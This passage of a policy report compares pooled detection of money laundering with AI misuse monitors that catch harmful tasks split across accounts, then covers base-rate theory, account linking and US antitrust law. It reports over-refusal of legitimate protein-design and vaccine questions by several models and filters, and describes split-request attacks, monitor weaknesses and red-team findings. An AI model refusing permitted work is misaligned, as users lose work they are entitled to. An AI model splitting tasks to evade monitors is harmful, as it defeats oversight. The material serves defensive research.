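|---|---|---|
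| Each institution alone, fixed rules | up to 25% | (baseline) |
| Each institution alone, machine learning | over 50% | about 40% |
| Each institution alone, federated learning | 60–70% | 40% |
| One country, protected data | about 60% | nearly 80% |
| One country, protected data, federated learning between countries | about 70% | over 75% |
| All six countries, protected data | about 75% | about 80% |
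| All six countries, unprotected data | about 80% | over 75% |

The Hub's best-known result, that pooling finds three times as many launderers and cuts false alarms by up to 80%, compares machine learning on pooled data with fixed rules at a single institution. It therefore combines the effects of pooling and machine learning. An institution that replaced its rules with machine learning and shared nothing would find more than twice as many launderers. Pooling across all six countries then raises the share of launderers found from a little over half to between 75% and 80%, which is still a large gain, about one and a half times as many.

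TMNL covered one country, so the national figures are the most relevant to it. In this simulation, a national pool did more to spare innocent customers from false alarms than to help investigators find launderers. The protected national pool found about 60% of launderers, less than ten percentage points more than machine learning found at separate institutions, though the noise probably lowered the pool's detection rate by a few points. For every 100 false alarms that the rules had produced, machine learning at separate institutions left about 60, and the national pool left little more than 20.

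The kind of information institutions share affects what they can detect. Federated learning helped each institution recognise launderers among its own customers, but it often missed connections between launderers at different institutions because no institution could see both ends of a payment. In the $27,000 example, federated learning would be like training all three tellers better without telling any of them about the other two deposits.

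Aurora's conditions favoured pooling. The Hub chose complex schemes because they were "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project", and schemes that cross institutions are hard for a single institution to see. Every institution recorded its data in the same format with nothing missing, and the launderers never changed their methods. Most of the models also learned from examples labelled as guilty or innocent, which real banks rarely have in such numbers. The Hub called for pilots that use real data and run alongside banks' existing systems.

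A second phase of Project Aurora may provide real-world evidence. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* web page, this phase began in July 2025 with a call for case studies of privacy technology in use, and a workshop was due to follow in Stockholm that October. Its aims include a series of real-world trials that could grow into a pilot. The Hub does not appear to have published any detection figures from this phase.

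### Project Hertha: the same model with and without shared information

*Project Hertha*, a later simulation by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, separates the effect of sharing from the effect of better software by giving every party equivalent machine-learning models. It used a year of simulated data, with 308 million payments among 1.8 million personal accounts at eight banks and 2,000 planted laundering schemes of ten types.

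Hertha tested a more limited kind of pooling than Aurora. The banks did not share their records. The operator of the payment system, which carries transfers between all of them, looked for suspicious patterns and sent each bank a risk score for its accounts. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each party. The banks knew much more about their own customers, including their payments by other methods such as cash.

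Working alone, the banks found 44% of the illicit accounts and the operator found 39%. When the banks fed the operator's scores into their own models, they found 49%. The Hub called this a "material, but small improvement".

The effect on innocent customers was similar in size. About 1% of accounts were illicit, and each model flagged the riskiest 1%. For every 100,000 accounts, the banks alone would flag 440 of the 1,000 illicit accounts and 560 innocent ones. With the operator's scores, they would flag 490 illicit accounts and 510 innocent ones.

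The scores helped most with schemes that used many accounts at several banks, and doubled detection accuracy for some of them. They helped little, or made detection worse, with schemes that used few accounts or mixed cash with transfers. They were also more useful against types of scheme that were not in the models' training data, where the share of accounts found rose from 33% to 41%. The gain from a real pool therefore depends on how many launderers split their activity across banks, which neither simulation can show.

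Hertha also suggests that TMNL's lack of feedback was a serious handicap. The operator's model found 39% of illicit accounts when it could learn from confirmed cases. Without those examples, it had to look for anything unusual and found 6%, and more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. However many payments it covers, a pool may never do much better than that if its members don't report which alerts led to real launderers.

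### A monitor that reads across AI accounts

In a comparable experiment on AI misuse, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built software that split difficult hacking exercises among separate AI conversations, as if each came from a different account. An ordinary monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack by AI agents.

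Their own monitor begins with the same check, in which an ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the request and its surrounding conversation into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts about similar things. It compares this list with the average for each existing group of conversations. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. The system keeps the most suspicious items in each group and discards duplicates.

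Most requests are answered without further checks. But if a request looks suspicious by itself, or its group has built up enough moderately suspicious items from different sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious of those items. It refuses the request if the combination looks like one harmful project, and otherwise allows it.

The monitor in this design groups requests by subject, so nobody has to establish that two accounts belong to the same person. That makes it useful when a user ID reveals nothing, but it can also link requests from unrelated people, as can a log of DNA fragments linked only by their contents. Two security researchers who have never met could be studying the same software, and the monitor would group their requests together.

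Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding the attacks among harmless conversations with coding assistants and chatbots. They compared it with an ordinary monitor that used the same language model, so their results, unlike Aurora's, do not combine the effect of pooling with the effect of better software.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
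|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. To catch 85% of attacks, the ordinary monitor had to refuse about twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor that read across accounts. The cross-account monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to roughly 99% of requests. The rest had to wait while the second language model read the evidence.

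An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so an attacker might have obtained several useful answers first. In the slowest detections, the attacker still completed about 25 harmful steps before being caught, compared with 37 under the ordinary monitor.

The false alarms would also be hard to tolerate. A provider that refused 1.47% of a million harmless conversations a day would turn away 14,700. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew very large. They treated hacking exercises as forbidden so that the monitor would have something realistic to detect, so a company's actual policy might avoid some of these refusals but might also produce others.

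Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor while able to see all its scores and groups. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed a review, and that ambiguous items stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The final design, which produced the figures above, partly fixes both problems. The testing also showed that the monitor could, unexpectedly, help catch people trying to break a model's safeguards. They tend to reuse versions of the same attempt in new sessions, and the monitor became more likely to flag them as those versions accumulated.

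*TwinGate* (2026) describes another monitor for traffic that a company cannot trace to particular users. The monitor caught more split attacks than two ordinary filters did at the same rate of false alarms. These results depend heavily on how many false alarms a company will accept. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that adapted versions of both monitors stopped no attacks when limits on false blocks were very low and the company could not link the accounts.

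### Adding up what one user has obtained

A company that can link requests to one user can keep a history for that user instead of comparing every user with every other. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in an earlier experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious questions and had a language model judge them together. The score measured how well a detector ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judging the questions together raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but a smaller, specially trained model's only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both gave more false alarms when users' histories contained mostly harmless questions, as most real histories do.

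Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman published in August 2026, records what a user has obtained. Users may give a false reason for wanting something, but the model's answers show what they received. For each conversation, the experts' checklist becomes a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each component the user received. Magnet combines these strings with a bitwise OR, which puts a 1 in every position where at least one string has a 1.

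As a harmless example, suppose a company wants to know who is planning a surprise party. Its checklist has five components: a guest list, a cake recipe, a venue, invitations and a playlist. On Monday a user gets a cake recipe and a playlist, on Wednesday another cake recipe, and on Friday invitations.

| Conversation | Components obtained | Running record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 01001 | 01001 |
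| Wednesday | 01000 | 01001 |
| Friday | 00010 | 01011 |

The second cake recipe changes nothing, since that position already holds a 1. After Friday the user has three of the five components, so *k*/*n* is 3/5, or 60%. If the company had set its threshold at 60%, Magnet would now flag the user. A hundred conversations about the weather would not have changed this, because they add only zeros and a 1 never turns back into a 0.

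That permanence helps against patient attackers, but it is a drawback for everyone else. Someone who bakes in March, makes a playlist in June and sends wedding invitations in September has the same record as the party planner. Isak and Dressman do not describe an expiry date for old components. A company could add one, but it would then miss attackers willing to wait.

On the 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for the detector that judged each conversation separately. A third detector, which picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement came from looking across conversations, and Magnet's particular method added only three points. Magnet was steadier, however, when Isak and Dressman filled a user's history with copies of one conversation. With 25 copies, Magnet still caught 66% of the attacks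 in that test, while the third detector's rate fell from 59% to 43%.

Magnet's score for combined accuracy implies that about 95% of its flags were correct. But the test set was balanced between attacks and harmless use, unlike real traffic. If the two halves were equal, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless users. If one user in a thousand were assembling something dangerous, then for every guilty user Magnet would flag about 35 innocent ones, and it would miss a quarter of the guilty. A company could use such flags to choose accounts for human review, but they would hardly justify closing accounts.

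Isak and Dressman also measured how much splitting helps an attacker. In 1,080 attempts on nine models, the average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one request, 26% when it came in several messages within one conversation, and 37.4% when it came in separate sessions. An attempt counted as a success if the answers together met at least half the criteria for the task.

### From one company to several

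The experiments ran both Magnet and the monitor that reads across accounts as if one company saw all the traffic, so they show what complete pooling might achieve if companies lost no information in the exchange. If the party planner split the requests across three companies, one might provide the cake recipe, another the invitations and the third the playlist. The companies' records would be 01000, 00010 and 00001. Each company would see only one of the five components, and no record would come near the threshold.

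Research by Erik Jones and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, provides some evidence that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own. Isak and Dressman used models from one family in each attempt and left attacks that combine several families to future work.

The two designs would require rival companies to share different information. With Magnet, the three companies could combine their records by exchanging only the strings of ones and zeros, which would reveal much less than the conversations. But they would need the same checklist and some way of knowing that three accounts belonged to one person. Magnet assumes they can already link the accounts, but doing so might require them to reveal who their customers are. The monitor of Brown and colleagues doesn't need to link accounts, but its second language model has to read what customers wrote, so companies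 that used it together would have to send their customers' requests to one another or to a central body.

These experiments also don't test sharing information after an institution becomes suspicious, which is what section 314(b), COSMIC and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement mostly provide for. Aurora pooled ordinary payments, or what models learned from them. Hertha's operator searched every transfer, and the AI monitors scan all the traffic. The experiments' results therefore support broad monitoring much more directly than they support exchanging occasional warnings.

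No published test seems to have used the combined records of several real AI providers. The nearest real case involves only Anthropic. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 operation in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by joining evidence from separate sessions, all held in its own records. Banks have come a little closer to a joint test. AMLP Forum's *Swift with 13 global banks develop AI driven privacy focused tools* reports on trials by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, in which participants could check intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. But the trials used more than 10 million test transactions, so they also provide little evidence of how many real offenders the banks would have caught.

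AI researchers could fill part of this gap without using real records. They could divide the accounts in Brown and colleagues' simulated traffic among three imaginary companies and run the monitor separately at each, as Aurora did with its 29 institutions. They could then repeat the test with the companies sharing only their most suspicious items, and again with the companies sharing everything. The first run would show how much of the monitor's 11-point advantage remains when each company sees a third of the accounts, and the second would show how much of the lost advantage the companies regain by sharing a few warnings.

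## What theory says about linking the pieces

Even if every company pooled its records, innocent customers would far outnumber people splitting requests between them, and the companies would still have to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. Two computer security results, both more than twenty years old, explain why these problems are hard to overcome.

### Why rare offenders make most flags wrong

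*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and the test detects 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Many people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

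Axelsson then applied the same arithmetic to a small computer network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records were evidence of a break-in. If a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 innocent records, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be.

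Catching more break-ins helps much less than reducing false alarms. At the lower false-alarm rate, if a detector caught 70% of break-ins instead of all of them, about 58% of its alarms would still be correct. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to avoid false alarms. Research on power stations and factories suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

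### Three flags on one customer

Pooling seems to offer a solution, because companies could act only on customers whom several of them had flagged. Suppose three million innocent people use all three of the AI providers in a pool, and another 100 people are splitting harmful tasks across the same three. Each provider flags 1% of the innocent users and, on a generous assumption, all 100 splitters.

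A single provider would flag 30,000 innocent users along with the 100 splitters, so about 0.3% of its flags would be right. If the providers made their mistakes independently, the chance that all three flagged the same innocent user would be 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. About 3 innocent users would then have three flags, so 97% of users with three flags would be splitters.

But biologists ask every provider about biology, so their flags aren't independent. Suppose a user flagged by one provider has a 50% chance of being flagged by each further provider. Then 3,000,000 × 1% × 50% × 50%, or 7,500, innocent users would have three flags.

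| Whom the providers flag | Innocent users | Splitters | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users flagged by one provider | 30,000 | 100 | 0.3% |
| Users flagged by all three, independent mistakes | 3 | 100 | 97% |
| Users flagged by all three, overlapping mistakes | 7,500 | 100 | 1.3% |
| The same, but with only 20 splitters linked | 7,500 | 20 | 0.3% |

Before any flags, the odds that a user is a splitter are 1 to 30,000. A flag that catches every splitter and 1% of innocent users multiplies those odds by 100, so three independent flags multiply them by a million. If the flags' mistakes overlap, so that half of the innocent users with one flag would get another anyway, the first flag still multiplies the odds by 100, but the second and third each only double them. Together, the three flags multiply the odds by 400, about as much as 1.3 independent flags would (100^1.3 ≈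 400).

Statisticians have long known about this effect. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of sources with related errors is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. In the example, each new provider would only halve the number of innocent users whom every provider flagged. The pool would need ten providers before most of its flags were right, and all ten would have to flag every splitter.

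Even so, the overlapping flags have some value. Staff at one provider would have to review 30,100 people to find the 100 splitters, while a pool of three providers would have to review 7,600. At half an hour each, those 7,600 reviews would take about 3,800 hours, roughly a year's work for two people. Closing 7,600 accounts to stop 100 people would be much harder to defend than reviewing them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, but an AI provider that waits may give out the last piece.

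### Why the same customers get flagged everywhere

The 50% figure is invented, but the flags could overlap this much even if the providers used dissimilar software. Suppose that 60,000 of the three million innocent users are biologists, and each provider flags a random half of them and nobody else. Each provider then flags 30,000 people, or 1% of innocent users. An eighth of the biologists, again 7,500 people, get flags from all three. The flags overlap because the customers bring the same work to every provider.

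Some real customers take their questions to several companies. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* describes a Lassa fever vaccine project that its writer took to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Three companies therefore each had part of one person's questions about a dangerous virus, and the purpose was to prevent the disease.

Companies have trouble recognising such users from their questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a filter that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model, and it expected many false positives. In August it narrowed the filter, which cut the number of redirected biology questions by about 85% in its tests.

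*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refused legitimate questions about protein design. One model from each of three companies refused more than half: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Even with the least possible overlap between these refusals, all three models would refuse about a quarter of the questions.

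This only partly supports the example, because refusing a question differs from flagging an account. Most of the other models refused fewer than 7% of the harmless questions, and DeepSeek R1 tended to refuse different questions from the ones Anthropic's models refused. The overlap therefore depends on which companies join a pool, and a member that makes unusual mistakes can contribute more than one that agrees with everybody else.

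The companies' software can also add to the overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) had already found that groups of models all failed on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent.

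Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. AI providers that use language models to look for misuse could also flag the same innocent people.

### Many accounts or many people

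So far, the example assumes that the providers know which three accounts belong to each person. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) showed that when members of a network know one another only through messages, one party can nearly always appear as several unless a trusted authority vouches for identities.

Members of such a network could test whether two accounts belong to different parties by setting tasks that one party could not complete alone. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member could pass for ten members. They could also pool the identities that each had checked separately, which is close to what a group of AI providers might try. Douceur found that this works only under three conditions:

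- all members have nearly equal resources;
- they all check every identity at the same time;
- the number of members who must vouch for a newcomer is greater than the number of dishonest members.

Douceur argued that no large network could meet these conditions in practice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* categorised 90 later papers and found no general solution.

AI providers are in a better position than the members of Douceur's network, since they can take payments and ask for documents. But checks that each provider makes separately may not show whether accounts at different providers belong to the same customer. If three providers each confirm that a customer controls an email address, they still may not know whether they have one customer or three.

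Failures to link accounts also affect innocent and guilty users differently. A splitter has a reason to hide that three accounts belong to one person, while a biologist has none and may use the same name and address for all of them. If the providers can still link all the innocent users but only 20 of the 100 splitters, then 20 of the 7,520 people with three flags are splitters. That is about 0.3%, no better than one provider achieved alone, and the pool misses the other 80 splitters.

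In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proved that requests and visible account labels alone are not enough to tell whether someone later combines the answers. Reading requests more carefully therefore cannot fully solve the problem of detecting split requests.

### What payment and identity records add

A pool can identify splitters much more accurately if its members contribute evidence about who is behind the accounts. Suppose the providers found that each of those 20 splitters had paid for three accounts in different names with one card. Some innocent users will show the same pattern, for instance because colleagues in a laboratory share a card. If 1% of the 7,500 innocent users do, 75 of them remain under suspicion alongside the 20 splitters. The share of correct flags rises from 0.3% to 21%. Another set of flags based on what customers asked would only have doubled the odds that a flag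 was correct.

A card can link accounts because somebody outside the pool has already checked the customer. Douceur noted that many computer systems depend implicitly on such an authority, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses. He warned that these systems can become insecure if the authority changes its practices for unrelated reasons. AI providers that relied on card details would likewise depend on how carefully banks checked their customers.

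Shared records could have connected the September 11 hijackers. According to a passage quoted in *Finding Suspects Isn't the Problem* (2006), the hijackers had shared post office boxes, frequent flyer numbers, contact phone numbers and the credit card numbers they used to book flights. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) opposed searching everyone's data for patterns that might predict terrorism, but wanted security agencies to be able to find and combine information about specific suspects.

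These connections are much easier to see in hindsight, and many innocent flatmates share an address and a phone. The connections would have been most useful to an investigator who already suspected one of the men. This supports sharing information after suspicion arises, as banks do under section 314(b).

To identify the companies behind the distillation campaigns, Anthropic likewise relied on evidence beyond the prompts themselves, such as IP addresses.

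Verified identity can also explain why an innocent person asks suspicious questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a test of AI models' safeguards, includes 149 prompts that ask for research knowledge someone could misuse. SecureBio holds that models should refuse these prompts from the general public but answer them for verified researchers. The text of a prompt alone cannot establish which group the sender belongs to.

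Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life science professionals less restrictive safeguards. If providers could recognise each other's verified researchers, and this cleared 90% of the 7,500 innocent users, 750 would remain. With all 100 splitters linked, about 12% of flags would be right, up from 1.3%. But verification does not prove good intentions, so a pool that ignored every verified researcher would miss any who were splitting a harmful task.

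Sharing payment and identity records would also expose more about customers, although cryptographic methods can compare identifiers without revealing all of them.

### Why the experiments looked better

These limits are consistent with the experiments in which pooled monitoring beat separate monitoring. The experiments mostly measured whether pooling caught more offenders at a similar rate of false alarms, and a pooled monitor can do that even if most of the people it flags are innocent.

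The share of flags that are right also depends on how many innocent users there are for each splitter. The invented example has 30,000. With only 100 per splitter, the three providers would flag 25 innocent users and 100 splitters, so 80% of their flags would be right even though their mistakes still overlapped. Brown and colleagues tested their monitor with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Their ratios count conversations, not people, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the example, but they found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

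The kind of harmless traffic may matter as much as the amount. Brown and colleagues took their harmless traffic from general records of coding and web-browsing agents, without matching it to the tasks in the attacks. Sun and colleagues deliberately included 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions the attackers needed, so their test is much closer to the biologist's situation. This probably helps explain why adapted versions of existing monitors did so badly in it.

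In some experiments, the pooled data also included linking evidence that companies would have to obtain. Magnet had a user ID for every conversation, and Project Aurora's payments identified the sending and receiving accounts. Brown and colleagues' monitor didn't use identities, but it worked only if the pieces of an attack were similar enough to be placed in the same or related groups.

Researchers could test these explanations by adding honest biologists, with accounts at every company, to their simulated traffic. They could then compare how many of these biologists a pool flags when it shares only suspicious text and when it also shares payment details.

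## The legal texts on antitrust: when competitors may share warnings

AI developers that want to compare payment details or account records must get them from their competitors. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people injured by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. This risk has made the Frontier Model Forum's members cautious.

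Suppose a customer splits a harmful task across three AI developers, and one of them becomes suspicious. It could warn the other two and leave them to decide what to do. It could agree with them to refuse the customer. Or all three could agree to hold back their next models until they are better at detecting split requests. A court would treat a warning, a joint refusal and a joint delay very differently, even though people often call all three "safety cooperation".

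### Per se rules, the rule of reason and boycotts

Courts condemn some agreements without asking what effect they had. Price-fixing, the standard example, is illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend it by showing that the price was fair or that they meant well.

Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by making a product better. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

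Agreements to exchange information normally fall under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that the outcome depends largely on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. A few large companies dominate the AI market, which counts against developers who share warnings. It helps their case that an account identifier and a description of worrying behaviour contain nothing about prices or future products, though they may let a rival identify a valuable customer.

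An agreement not to deal with somebody is a *group boycott*. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers had agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Court held that even if every state treated such copying as a legal wrong, the manufacturers could not band together to punish it. The Court has since narrowed the per se rule. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it said that courts had generally limited the rule to cases in which firms with market power cut off suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

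Courts would therefore probably apply the rule of reason to a joint refusal to serve someone suspected of building a weapon, since it isn't aimed at a competitor. A joint refusal over distillation is legally riskier. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with the American developers, so an agreement to shut them out would look a lot like the dress manufacturers' campaign against copyists.

It can also be hard to tell a boycott from separate decisions to act on the same warning. If three developers close the same account within an hour of a warning, the customer may claim that they secretly agreed to do so, but would need evidence beyond the similar decisions. In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against finance companies that had exchanged information about a struggling retailer's credit, because the complaint gave no plausible grounds for inferring an agreement.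 Developers could protect themselves by each recording their own reasons for each decision.

### Builders who ordered the same cement three times

The closest precedent for pooled detection is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), in which the Supreme Court considered how manufacturers had dealt with builders who abused a type of contract. A "specific job contract" let a builder buy the cement needed for a particular job at a fixed price. In practice, the builder didn't have to take the cement, and could buy elsewhere if the market price fell. If the price rose, the builder could insist on the contract price, but only for the amount the job required.

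Some builders signed contracts with several manufacturers for the same job. Suppose a road needs 1,000 barrels of cement, and the builder orders 1,000 from each of three manufacturers at $2 a barrel. Each manufacturer has a record of one ordinary order. The price then rises to $2.50, and the builder takes all 3,000 barrels. He uses 1,000 on the road and 2,000 elsewhere, saving $1,000 on cement that the contracts did not entitle him to.

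The manufacturers' association collected details of these contracts from its members and circulated them. It also sent checkers to find out how much cement the jobs really needed. A member could then spot the duplicate orders and refuse to deliver the excess.

The Court rejected the government's argument that this restrained trade. It held that competitors could gather and pass on information that helped prevent fraud. It also accepted the lists of customers with overdue bills that members had circulated, because the government had not shown any agreement about who should get credit, and each manufacturer had used its own judgment.

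Members reported their contracts routinely, whether or not they suspected the builder, so the association is a better precedent for a pool like TMNL than for banks' exchanges under section 314(b). Its task was also easier than AI developers' would be, because every contract named the job, which linked the orders, and a checker could work out how much cement a road needed.

The cement precedent has limits, because the manufacturers were protecting themselves from fraud, whereas a developer that warns others about a possible weapon is mostly protecting the public. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Court called the danger of fraud the "controlling circumstance" in the cement case, and refused to excuse box makers who had told one another their latest prices. A developer could reply that a customer who splits a forbidden task also obtains the developer's service by deception.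 Its better argument is that the box makers were exchanging prices, which a warning about misuse need not include.

### Why safety did not excuse the engineers

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for suppressing competition. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with potential clients until the clients had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that engineers competing on price would do careless work, making bridges and buildings dangerous.

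The Court did not need to decide whether that was true. It said that courts applying the rule of reason must judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and cannot accept the argument that competition is itself harmful. It called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". If competition in some industry endangers the public, Congress can change the law, but the companies cannot exempt themselves.

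This decision is a serious obstacle to a joint delay, because the delay is meant to make people safer by reducing competition to release new models. Just Security warns that courts could treat such a delay as a restriction on output, which may be illegal per se, and that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

Sharing warnings carries much less antitrust risk. After a developer tells a rival about a suspicious account, both can compete as hard as before for every other customer, so the developer does not have to justify the warning by arguing that competition is dangerous. It would face legal trouble only if the exchange reduced competition, for example by revealing what each company's largest customers were buying. In that case, it could not defend the exchange by arguing that it might have prevented weapons from being made.

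### The cybersecurity precedent

By 2014, some companies were also reluctant to tell competitors about cyber threats because their lawyers had advised them that doing so might raise antitrust concerns. That April, the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued a joint statement. They said that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" (quoted in Just Security). The agencies reasoned that threat information is usually technical, such as an IP address or the signature of a malicious program, and very different from prices or business plans.

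Some uncertainty remained, and Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or help one another deal with it, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the Act may have changed little about what was legal but done a lot to clarify the law.

The Act also requires companies to check what they send and remove any information that is not directly related to the threat and that they know identifies a particular person. They may use software to do this. A company could pass on an attacker's email address, but it would usually have to delete the names of employees who received the attacker's messages.

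The Act would seldom cover split requests, because it is about attacks on information systems. Someone who asks three AI developers for parts of a biological task is not attacking their computers. The Act is more likely to cover a split hacking task, since the finished attack would threaten somebody's system.

The Act may also have expired. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress renewed it in February 2026 only until the end of September, and that a House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would reauthorise it. Unless Congress has renewed it since, any threat information that companies have shared after September 30 is not protected by the Act. The Act still protects information they shared before it expired.

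### Missing guidelines and slower alternatives

In December 2024, the DOJ and FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, which would probably not have covered six of the largest AI developers. But they also explained how the agencies analysed such agreements, and companies' lawyers can no longer rely on that explanation.

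The agencies have asked for comments on a replacement. In July 2026 they were still working on it, according to *The Prompt* (2026), in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts what the new version should address. Several wanted safe harbors back. One asked the agencies to clarify how they view companies that share data through a common outside vendor. An answer would help DNA makers or AI developers that wanted a neutral host to compare their records. As of August, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks.

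A company can meanwhile ask the DOJ for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion on a specific plan. Just Security objects that these often take months, too long for a researcher who has just found a dangerous flaw. The objection is weaker for warnings about customers, because the Forum could ask for one letter covering its whole procedure, including what members send and who decides what to do about it. Members would then not need a new letter for each suspicious account.

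Lawyers disagree about how much these existing routes allow. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government could authorise the cooperation. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has allowed states to replace competition with regulation, but this shields private companies from antitrust law only if the state has clearly stated that policy and actively supervises what they do. To protect warnings this way, a state would need officials to review them regularly.

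### What the 2026 bill would protect

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to settle the matter for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or using AI in a way that significantly threatens national security;
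- AI substantially helping somebody to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies, with serious consequences;
- people losing much of their ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

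Companies must share in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines a purpose as exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves anything else. The recipient also needs reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of what it learns. For instance, a developer might let its misuse investigators read a warning but keep it from the sales staff.

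The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company raises it after somebody has sued. The company must then prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose, which gives it a strong reason to record why it sent each warning. A small developer could win and still have to pay for a long lawsuit.

Congress modelled the bill on the 2015 Act, but the two differ in ways that matter for warnings about customers.

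| | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Threats to information systems | Six kinds of AI risk |
| Personal information | Companies must remove what is unrelated to the threat | No rule |
| Lawsuits over sharing | Protects against antitrust and other claims | Protects against antitrust claims only |
| Proof of good faith | Not expressly assigned to the company | The company must prove it |
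| Joint delays | Not covered | Covered, after notice to the DOJ |

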